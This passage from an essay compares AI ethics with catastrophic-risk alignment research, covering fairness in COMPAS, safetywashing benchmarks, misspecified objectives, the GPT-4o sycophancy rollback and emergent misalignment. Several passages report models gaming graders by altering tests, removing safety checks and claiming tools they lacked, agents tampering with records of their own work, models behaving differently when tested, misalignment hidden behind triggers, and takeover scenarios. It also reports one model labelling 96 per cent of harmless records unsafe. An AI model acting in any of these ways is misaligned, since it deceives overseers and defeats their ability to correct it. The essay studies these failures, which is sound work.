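| PPV (70%) and FPR (11.0%) | Share of reoffenders missed | 74.3% | 40.0% |
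| FNR (40%) and FPR (11.0%) | Share of flagged people who reoffend | 84.5% | 70.0% |

In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If the positive predictive value and false-negative rate were the same for both groups, the identity implies that the false-positive rate would be 1.6 times higher for black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed fewer of the black defendants who reoffended. The recorded rates may be unfair too, because if the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in rates is due to policing.

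Better engineering helps. If the PPV in the example rises to 90 per cent, the false-positive rates fall to 6.7 and 2.9 per cent, so the tool flags fewer innocent people and the gap between the groups narrows. But only a perfect tool or equal base rates would remove the choice.

The effect of the choice depends on how the court uses the score. Suppose a high-risk label adds two years to a sentence. With the original figures, among people who would not have reoffended, those in the first group serve about three and a half months more on average. If the label instead brings help in finding work, the same gap benefits the first group. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

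So the claim about ethics is roughly right for this problem. The mathematics takes a few lines, and further research will not change the result. Someone must still decide who should bear the errors, and computer scientists have no special authority to make that decision.

Engineers often complain that ethics recommendations are too vague to carry out. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the Scoping Argument. Calls for justice or inclusivity may not specify what to change in a model's architecture or training. Part of the difficulty is that an engineer told to "make the tool fair" cannot do so until somebody decides which rates should be equal across groups.

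But many of the ethicists' recommendations aren't meant for engineers. Roytburg and Miller describe ethicists as favouring participatory design, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. A court can stop using a risk score without anyone changing the model. A similar complaint applies to alignment, since nobody knows how to write "try to do what the designer wants" as a training objective either.

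### Whose values a controlled system would follow

If catastrophic-risk research raised no disputes over values, it would differ from AI ethics in kind. Christiano's definition seems to support this distinction, because it leaves the designer to decide what the system should do. But Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the technical question of how to build values into a system is interrelated with the normative question of which values to build in.

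The normative and technical parts of alignment are interrelated because developers have to know what they are aligning a system with before they can do it. Gabriel distinguishes instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Suppose a man who has been trying to give up gambling asks an AI assistant for the best odds on tonight's match. His instructions are clear, and his revealed preferences, the ones his past choices show, also favour the bet. His ideal preferences, the ones he would have if he were well informed and thinking clearly, may not. The bet is against his financial interests, and his values may include obligations to his children. An assistant can learn his revealed preferences from his betting history, but no data set records what he would choose under ideal conditions, so the choice of what to align with changes the technical task.

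Gabriel thinks the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than for philosophers to discover the one true morality and give it to engineers. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, a later chapter that covers both fairer algorithms and AI safety, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) observe that most technical discussion concerns one person with one AI agent, and they call for work on social value alignment as well. A defendant, a victim and a judge may want different things from the same risk score, so aligning it with its user, the judge, would mean favoring the judge over the other two.

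More ambitious kinds of alignment need more agreement about values. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) quotes Gabriel's distinction between tying AI to some plausible scheme of human values, to avoid unsafe outcomes, and aligning it with the best scheme for a whole society or the world. Christiano, who has the smaller aim, told Casper that almost everything he cares about concerns very simple human preferences, such as staying alive. People who disagree about sentencing can still agree about that, so the contrast between the fields holds for the smaller aim.

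Even then, a dispute over values returns when somebody has to decide how much risk to accept. Christiano wants developers not to deploy systems with a "significant" risk of killing everyone. A cancer patient who hopes that AI will speed up medical research might accept a higher risk than a healthy person would. A low limit will hold back some safe systems, and a high one may let a dangerous system through, so regulators again face false positives and false negatives. Better measurement would reduce both errors, but people would still have to decide how to weigh one against the other.

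### Learning from mistakes

The two fields differ more clearly in the evidence available to them than in their disputes over values. ProPublica could compare the scores COMPAS gave in 2013 and 2014 with what the defendants did over the next two years. A court that has chosen a bad cut-off can change it, but after a takeover by an AI system there might be nobody left who is able to change anything.

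Present harms can be hard to observe, though. An employer never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have worked, and a prisoner cannot prove he would have stayed out of trouble if released. A correction may also come too late for the people whose cases revealed the error, but later defendants can benefit from it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that this difference makes alignment exceptionally hard. His argument runs roughly as follows:

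1. Developers train and test AI systems that are too weak to take over, and correct the bad behaviour they find.
2. At some point, they build a system that could take over if it tried.
3. That system faces opportunities that no earlier system had, so its good behaviour in tests may not continue.
4. If it does take over, nobody can retrain it. The developers therefore have to succeed on the first attempt that matters.

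In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but argues that they can learn from experiments and failures before it. He also accepts that alignment may be an unusually unfair problem, because researchers usually choose problems that look just within reach, while people chose alignment for its importance and nobody has made sure it can be solved.

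A parachutist also gets only one first jump, but the manufacturer can drop weighted dummies beforehand. Those tests are informative because a parachute opens the same way with or without a person attached. Tests would be less informative for the model Christiano described to Casper, which recognises a test and behaves differently outside it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well tests of weaker systems predict the behaviour of stronger ones.

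*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's view that it is more than 98 per cent likely. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* holds that lessons from current models are relevant to more powerful ones, and doubts that a method that shows no sign of working now will work later. This doubt would count against some of Christiano's research. He chose a theoretical approach because he feared that the failures he cared about might be hard to study until shortly before they became catastrophic.

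Christiano also looks for warning signs. Asked how he would judge whether GPT-4 might kill everyone, he said he would first test whether it could take over if it tried. If a model could, he would then look for sudden shifts to new ways of cheating its reward. If the training might plausibly lead to a takeover attempt, he would expect the developer to show why it was confident that none would happen.

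The Hugging Face break-in supports both sides. People could still stop the agents and investigate, so researchers could learn from a failure before the critical try. But the agents had tampered with records of their own work. Warning signs help only while people can trust the evidence, and a more capable system might leave less of it.

Catastrophic-risk researchers need some methods that auditors can often do without, such as tests designed for a system that may be trying to pass them. Experience is also least reliable as a guide to the failures they fear most.

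### Which problems improve as models do

A problem that disappears as models become more capable needs little special research. Some people think bias is like this, since a more capable model should better understand what discrimination is and follow an instruction to avoid it. Others expect ordinary progress to solve alignment. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested such claims on the models of the time in *Safetywashing* (2024).

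They scored 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading comprehension, and combined the results into one capability score for each model. They then used a rank correlation to check whether more capable models also did better on safety benchmarks. The correlation is 100 per cent if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −100 per cent if one order reverses the other. A positive figure in the table means that more capable models tended to look safer.

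| What the benchmark is supposed to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Usefulness for experiments on scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Bias, where the text leaves the answer open | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
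| Bias, where the text gives the answer | BBQ Disambiguated | 76.8% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting tricks written by people to bypass safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

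For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general ability. A company could train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

The results do not separate ethics from safety. As models became more capable, bias and resistance to jailbreaks mostly did not improve, and flattery got worse. Scores did improve on some benchmarks, including moral knowledge, which sounds like an ethics topic, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that safety researchers had adopted for their own experiments.

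Some of the figures show less than they seem to. A high correlation for GPQA suggests that a science exam is a poor measure of whether people can supervise a superhuman system, not that more capable models have solved the problem. The test's design nearly guarantees the weapons result, because models lose marks for knowing more. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. Their 40 per cent cut-off for "low" is a convention, and they apply it inconsistently, calling a correlation of −49.9 per cent low.

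They went on to call alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" and wanted measurement to replace it. Later studies show that the measurements still need much work. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether tests of the same concept ranked the models alike. Tests of safety concepts often did not. Accuracy on BBQ followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than it followed other bias tests, which fits the earlier finding about its disambiguated half. Yet Desai and colleagues report that a BBQ score is often the only bias result companies publish with new commercial models. A company could therefore report falling bias when its model had mainly become better at reading.

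Tests of agents have similar defects. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and says which were unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), by Wang, Han and colleagues, reports that a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, above five of the 21 models tested. The measure rewards both catching unsafe records and being right, and the program would catch every unsafe record and be right about 53 per cent of the time, because that is the share of records that are unsafe.

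Wang and colleagues also compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks, and each benchmark ranked them differently. Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest on AgentHarm because it completed the smallest share of harmful tasks, but on R-Judge it labelled 96 per cent of harmless records unsafe. Its AgentHarm result may partly reflect limited ability, since a model that can't finish a harmful task also scores as safe.

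Improvements in agents' safety and capability are only partly correlated, though, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures. Fine-tuning models for safety made them less vulnerable than scaling alone would have predicted. This is encouraging evidence that such failures are tractable, but it concerns risks like obeying malicious instructions hidden in a web page. There is also no benchmark for a system that behaves well only until it can take over.

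### When one field's safeguard hurts the other's aim

Casper expected work on present harms to help with catastrophic ones, and some of it will. But a safeguard designed for one field can also work against the other's aims. Stability AI delayed its image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 to retrain it without sexual or otherwise unsuitable images. According to a commenter on Christiano's post, the filter apparently also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and the model became worse at drawing people. The backlash seemed to convince many users that they had to train models themselves. The commenter knew of one person who had bought a machine with four advanced chips to do this, and had heard rumours of another.

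One confirmed purchase is weak evidence, but a filter meant to prevent offensive or abusive images could plausibly spread hardware and training skills among people whom no company or regulator supervises. Those who worry about many people having dangerous models would count that as a harm.

Making chatbots inoffensive could also speed up the race towards more dangerous systems. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after it posted racist messages. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, far fewer companies would have bought access to it and investors would have had less reason to fund its successors. The techniques that protect users from abuse also make AI easier to sell. Nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without them, so the size of this effect is unknown.

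A medical model that makes fewer mistakes is safer for patients, but Ren and colleagues found that more capable models also contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Developers can try to remove the dangerous knowledge, though this might also make the model less useful to honest biologists.

Alignment may worsen a problem AI ethicists care about, the concentration of power. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai described a future in which a few corporations build all the competitive AI systems. If those systems reliably did what their designers wanted, their developers or governments could gain unprecedented power. Dai wrote that some people might consider this worse than extinction and therefore oppose alignment research, though he did not necessarily agree. He asked why researchers should not instead work on AI that tries to satisfy the values of humanity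 as a whole.

Christiano answered that AI could concentrate power no matter how many companies built it, because owners would no longer need many workers to make a profit or to run an oppressive state. He argued that people who dislike this prospect should oppose particular applications, or the development of AI itself, instead of hoping that nobody can control it. He also doubted that a technology could be able to pursue humanity's overall values but not those of a smaller group, as Dai's alternative would require. If he is right, better alignment techniques will not protect people from those who own the systems.

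## Misspecified objectives as a shared cause

The case for unification looks for one cause behind both kinds of harm, and the candidate with the most research behind it is the misspecified objective. As a system gets better at its proxy (the measurable stand-in), people lose some of what they wanted. The argument has three premises:

1. Many of the harms AI does now come from systems that optimise a proxy.
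2. An AI catastrophe would come from a far more powerful system that optimises a proxy.
3. If the same mechanism produces both, and the systems differ only in power, the harms have one cause.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalise the idea in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They begin with King Midas, who starved because he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and made no exception for food. Their clearest modern example is software that ranks posts and videos by engagement, which they think contributes to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarisation. They also repeat a warning from safety researchers that better optimisation will amplify such harms unless people also get better at specifying goals.

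### How a useful proxy becomes harmful

Suppose a system divides ten units of effort between two things that people value, *x* and *y*. In a social media feed, *x* might be entertainment and *y* accurate news. People's true utility is ln *x* + ln *y*, so an extra unit of either is worth less the more of it they have. The system's objective is a proxy that rewards only *x*.

| *x* (the proxy) | *y* | True utility |
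|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

At first the proxy works, and a company that tested the system as it moved from the first row to the second would have good evidence that its measure was sensible. By the third row people are no better off than when they started. After that they lose another 2.3 with each further tenfold cut in *y*, without limit, while the proxy barely rises. The last step in the table raises *x* by less than 0.1 per cent.

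A weak system might never get past the middle of this table, while a strong one with the same objective would reach the bottom. The case for unification depends on a bad news feed and a catastrophe being related in this way.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. In their model the world has a number of attributes, such as *x* and *y*, and people's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so the world cannot have unlimited amounts of everything. A designer gives a robot a proxy that leaves out at least one attribute, and the robot improves the proxy as far as it can. For any level of utility, however low, the robot eventually brings people down to it, whichever attributes the designer included. The theorem has two conditions:

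- For every level of utility, the set of achievable states that are at least that good is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition is both necessary and sufficient. Without it, a robot could push some incomplete proxy as far as possible while utility kept returning to an acceptable level. When the condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. In the example, another unit of *x* is worth about 1/*x*, which shrinks towards zero as *x* grows.

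The numbers above illustrate the proof. The states with a utility of at least 2.77 run from *x* = 2 to *x* = 8, so the highest proxy score among them is 8. The system can beat that score by taking a little more from *y*, so it will leave the acceptable states. The same reasoning works for any lower level of utility.

The second condition matters for policy. If a law stopped *y* from falling below 3, the system would stop at (7, 3), where utility is 3.04 and people are better off than at the start. With a floor of 1, it would stop at (9, 1), where utility is 2.20 and they are worse off. People can limit the damage from a bad objective without correcting it if they know which neglected value needs a floor.

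Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward revenue and engagement quality. True utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

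A proxy can also fail even when it includes everything the designer wants. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that rewards the goal but also gives a small reward for a means to it. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but takes 100 steps each time, an average of one point per step. If the designer mistakenly gives 5 points for each step spent at the means, the agent earns the most by staying there and never reaching the goal. Money and computing power are means to many goals, so a similar mistake could lead a system to accumulate them for their own sake.

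Both results concern the long run, and most deployed systems stop optimising well before then. Neither result shows how long the decline takes or that it ends in extinction. The evidence from real systems is more varied.

### Health costs in place of health needs

American health systems have limited places in programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs, so many use an algorithm to decide who would benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial algorithm that predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients were less likely to get a place than equally sick white patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that this happened because white patients have better access to care, so they seek more treatment and have higher medical costs for the same illness.

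According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups. An auditor who checked only its accuracy at this task would have found nothing wrong. The fault lay in the label, the quantity the developers had trained the algorithm to predict.

*Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that correcting the bias would have raised the proportion of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was much fairer and more accurate. Fairness and accuracy could improve together because the old label had measured the wrong thing, whereas a court that uses COMPAS has to trade one kind of fairness against another. Finding a better label need not take much data. A tool called AEquity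 compared three candidates (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) and identified the least biased using the records of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available.

The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* repeats the study's caution that other uses may differ. The algorithm is still about as clear a case of a misspecified objective as AI ethics has. But the danger in the worked example came from pushing a proxy too far, whereas here the proxy, cost, understated Black patients' needs from the start. A more powerful algorithm would have predicted costs more precisely and still left out many of the same patients. The case therefore supports the premise that proxies cause present harms, but it gives much less support to the claim that only power separates those harms from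 a catastrophe.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

An update to ChatGPT is closer to the worked example. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each answer. In April 2025 it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It began releasing the new version of GPT-4o on 24 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

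OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version was sycophantic, and that beyond flattering people it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says that the new version endorsed harmful content. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

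OpenAI thinks that the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings are a good measure of quality only up to a point. The company called this an early assessment, and each change had looked beneficial on its own, so it is uncertain how much the rating buttons contributed to the sycophancy.

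The tests shared a weakness with the training. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users and judged it by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their usage, and their preferences in side-by-side comparisons. A model that has learned to win approval will probably do well on a test of approval. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but its launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call".

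Its first post promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is probably a better proxy, but still an imperfect one, since someone could be satisfied for years with a chatbot that encouraged a delusion.

Of the three cases here, this one best supports treating ethics and catastrophic risk as one problem. It put current users at risk, including some who were asking for deeply personal advice, and its cause was a training method that alignment researchers study because they expect it to go wrong in more capable systems. Ren and colleagues had already found that sycophancy tended to increase with capability. The case also exposed a gap in how OpenAI categorized risks. The company's safety evaluations before launch had concentrated on harm by malicious users, and it did not treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a release. OpenAI has since promised to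 treat such problems as reasons to delay one.

### Bad advice and villainous answers

Betley and colleagues (2025) found what seems to be an even closer link. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to make quick cash, and advocated eradicating humanity. The same narrow change in training had produced both abuse of individual users and hostility to humanity as a whole.

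In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. They then asked each model 44 questions. Some invited the model to seek power, for example by asking what it would do as ruler of the world, and others came from vulnerable users. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

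To find out why, they compared the models' internal activity before and after the training, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into components that people can often interpret. One component, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, and that training it to give bad advice makes it more likely to imitate the bad characters on every subject.

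If this is right, one component inside the model helps cause both kinds of harm, and a single remedy might address them. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a model that had become misaligned by training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar components in four openly available models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned, compared with less than half a per cent after training on good advice. Most of the components that could cause misalignment related to pursuing power and control.

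Other researchers have had more trouble reproducing these results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein, who tested 12 open models and found consistent misalignment in only two, mainly the largest. They repeated the training with different random seeds, which determine chance elements such as the order of the examples. Vetter and colleagues used one seed for all their experiments, so their success with all four models is weak evidence of how often the effect would recur.

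The quick cure may also be less reliable. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a single model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to cure the model, and it resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round made the model misaligned again. This result is a reason to check answer lengths before believing in a cure, though it doesn't refute the OpenAI experiment, which used a different model and different data.

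Models with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned behaviour can also have very different profiles. Domingues and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight behaviours separately, including abuse, discrimination, sycophancy, anti-human sentiment and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier found that models trained on insecure code talked more about wanting control or violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Strengthening the toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. An auditor who finds little discrimination in a model therefore can't conclude that it is free of anti-human sentiment, or the reverse.

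Emergent misalignment is also an odd example of a misspecified objective, because the experimenters asked for bad behaviour and got more of it than they asked for. The accidental version is reward hacking, where a system earns its reward without doing the task. The OpenAI group studied a model trained on programming problems with a grader that did not detect altered tests. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80 per cent of the time. It gave no misaligned answers on the main set of questions, but it became more likely to answer as if it had used tools it did not have and to remove safety checks that slowed it down. In this experiment, an accidentally misspecified objective led to failures that catastrophic-risk researchers care about, but to none of the abuse. Domingues and colleagues cite later studies in which reward hacking did lead to broad misalignment, so the question is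 still open.

### Harms from systems that do what people asked

Proxies cause many present harms, but other harms come from systems that meet their specification. An accurate face-recognition system can help the police of a repressive state find every member of a banned party. Its objective is not misspecified, and a better one would make the system worse for the people it tracks. If police software had the weakness that *Gender Shades* found, correcting it would remove an injustice but also make darker-skinned women easier to track.

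Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe make a broader version of this criticism in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They object to the assumption that designers are benevolent and that harm comes from a gap between intention and result. People who control a system can choose its goals, sometimes knowing that those goals are bad for people with less influence. Netflix released viewing records for a public contest that did improve its recommendations, but subscribers sued over their privacy. American law protects video records unusually well, and Netflix cancelled a second contest after the lawsuit. Raji and Dobbe doubt that it would have done so without the legal threat, and note that screen addiction, where the law is weaker, has not had a comparable effect on companies' decisions.

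They also point to harms that happen before a system is used. Companies train face-recognition models on millions of people's faces, and pay workers low wages to label images, some of them disturbing. Changing the model's objective would not raise those workers' wages.

Accident investigators often blame something other than the objective too. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Journalists focused on the software, which had not recognised a pedestrian outside a crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". The operator was looking at a phone, and managers rarely reviewed operators' behaviour afterwards, though they could have. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida after failing to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system but relied on it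 too much to react.

A misspecified objective only explains a harm if people can identify the objective and if changing it would have prevented the harm. Without that test, the idea fits every accidental harm, because any organisation that causes one must have been aiming at something slightly different from what it should have wanted. The hospital's cost label passes the test, and so, less certainly, do OpenAI's thumbs-up buttons. Someone could argue that Uber was using miles driven as a proxy for a safe car, but preventing its accident required managers to watch the recordings.

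Raji and Dobbe do include one clear proxy failure. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent 62 million dollars over five years on a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson. Privacy law kept Watson from learning from patient records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles, which were a poor proxy. When a new drug worked dramatically for some tumours, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines based on very few patients, but Watson could not learn from so few cases. The tool did no harm because no physician trusted it enough to use it on patients before the project ended.

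*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) attributes continuing harms to a "sociotechnical gap" between what society needs and what engineers can provide. Dobbe later extended this criticism in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report. On this view, people who study only the objective will miss most of what goes wrong. That is a fair criticism of alignment research as an account of AI ethics, but it doesn't show that alignment researchers are wrong about the systems they fear. In those cases, the people around the system may have lost the power to correct it.

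### Misspecified for whom?

An objective is misspecified only relative to what somebody wants. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, which is whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals, from social alignment. Social alignment concerns the system's effects on larger groups or society, including costs to people outside the decision (externalities).

Suppose that, in the worked example, *x* is a company's profit and *y* is something the public values. A system that moves to (9.99, 0.01) has done almost exactly what its operator wanted, so its direct alignment is excellent but its social alignment is terrible. Anyone who calls its objective misspecified is judging it by the public's utility, not the company's.

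| Case | Did the system serve its operator? | Who else bore a cost? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-cost algorithm | No, if the hospital wanted to find the sickest patients | Black patients who missed extra care | A better label |
| GPT-4o update | No, and OpenAI withdrew it within days | Users who received bad advice | Different reward signals and tests |
| Netflix contest | Yes | Subscribers whose records it exposed | Privacy law |
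| Accurate face recognition in a repressive state | Yes | Dissidents and their families | Limits on who may use it |

Operators have their own reason to fix the cases in the first two rows, and engineers can do most of that work. Fixing the last two requires someone to overrule the operator. Korinek and Balwit make the same division. They recommend more robust implementation for direct alignment and say social alignment requires governance, both to enforce existing norms on developers and operators and to create new norms for AI systems themselves. Explaining why a company would choose a measure that benefits it at others' expense requires examining its incentives.

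This division does not match the one between AI ethics and catastrophic-risk research. The hospital algorithm, a topic in AI ethics, is a failure of direct alignment. Catastrophic risk is partly a problem of social alignment, because a laboratory that risks killing everyone imposes nearly all of that risk on outsiders. It is also a problem of direct alignment, because a system that killed everyone would have failed its operator too.

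Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a single human, whose utility the robot either serves or damages, and they leave the aggregation of several people's preferences to future work. Until someone does that work, their theorem applies directly to a designer who makes a mistake. To apply it to a designer who does not care about others, we would have to treat society as the designer, even though society doesn't write the reward function.

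### When the specification is right and the learned goal is wrong

Some of the failures that catastrophic-risk researchers fear do not come from a misspecified objective either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates this with an agent that plays a video game and is rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin could nearly always be collected by going to the end of the level, so the agent learned to go there and kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere. The designers had specified the goal correctly, but the agent learned a different one that nearly always earned the same reward in training.

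*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure in which a system competently pursues a goal that worked in training but has bad results in new situations. The definition includes competence because a system that became incompetent in a new situation would do less damage. The paper gives examples from several kinds of deep-learning system and describes hypothetical ways the failure could lead to catastrophe.

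The remedy that helped the hospital would not have helped the coin agent, because the agent's reward was already correct. Its designers would have had to move the coin around during training. That is easy once someone has noticed the problem, but the designers of a much more capable system may not know which patterns in its training will break down later. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that ordinary improvements can make things worse, because an agent that has learned the wrong goal will pursue it more effectively as it gets better at predicting the results of its actions.

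AI ethics also has a version of this problem. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to detect skin cancer using accurately labeled photographs, in which doctors have usually placed a ruler beside suspicious moles. The classifier may learn to look for rulers and then miss cancers at clinics that never use them, even though the labels were correct. Both fields therefore have to deal with bad specifications and with systems that learn the wrong thing from good ones. Unlike this classifier, however, an agent with the wrong goal can make plans to achieve it.

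Emergent misalignment fits this description better than it fits the proxy explanation. Training rewarded insecure code, and the model learned something like the character of a person who would write it.

### Whether a repair at low power holds at high power

Even where the same mechanism causes both harms, a fix that works on weak systems might fail on strong ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two fixes for their robot. The first is to stop it from changing anything the proxy leaves out, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. They admit this is hard when the list of omitted things is long and partly unknown. The second is for a person to revise the proxy regularly, rewarding whatever matters most at that moment.

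In the worked example, the person would first reward *x*, because at (2, 8) another unit of *x* is worth about four times as much as another unit of *y*. At (5, 5) the two are worth the same, and the person should stop the system or start holding the balance. This is easy if the system moves one unit between reviews, but if it moves 7.9 units, it will already be at (9.9, 0.1) by the first review.

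The guarantee therefore depends on the system changing the world slowly compared with the time people need to react. It also requires that the system does not waste resources. If it could destroy any amount of *y* for a tiny gain in *x*, the safest policy would be to switch it off immediately. Finally, people must still be able to change the objective, and the system must not prevent them from doing so.

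All of this held for the hospital algorithm, which produced scores and did not stop researchers from comparing them with patients' health. It also held for GPT-4o, but by a smaller margin. OpenAI took about three days to act and another day or so to finish the rollback, while the model talked to a large share of its 500 million weekly users. The record-tampering by the agents that attacked Hugging Face is an early sign of how the last condition could fail.

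Attempts to repair emergent misalignment are a more direct warning, because they can hide the problem without removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a study of three methods that developers use in production. The methods reduced misaligned answers, but some of the remaining ones appeared only after particular triggers, including harmless prompts. In another experiment, stopping training early removed the problem in one model but only hid it in a second, where ordinary test questions would not reveal it.

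## Corporate incentives and concentrated power as shared causes

The other possible shared cause is the incentives and power of the organisations that build and use AI, which may see little reason to prevent harm that falls on other people.

Some people blame the same executives for both kinds of harm. Democracy Now! broadcast a statement by Wynd Kaufmyn, an engineer and professor who is probably the first person to go to jail for protesting against AI development. Kaufmyn said that AI was fuelling surveillance and taking people's jobs, and that the chief executives knew they were putting all of humanity at risk.

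This view holds that competition makes companies spend too little on preventing either kind of harm, and that a few people's control over AI causes injustice now and could lead to catastrophe later. The two claims are in some tension, because the first implies that there is too much competition and the second that there is too little.

### How a race erodes precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled developers competing to be first with a very powerful AI. Their model works as follows:

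1. Each firm has a capability, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
2. Precautions slow a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The firm with the highest score builds the AI.
3. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
4. A firm values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which ranges from 0 (it doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

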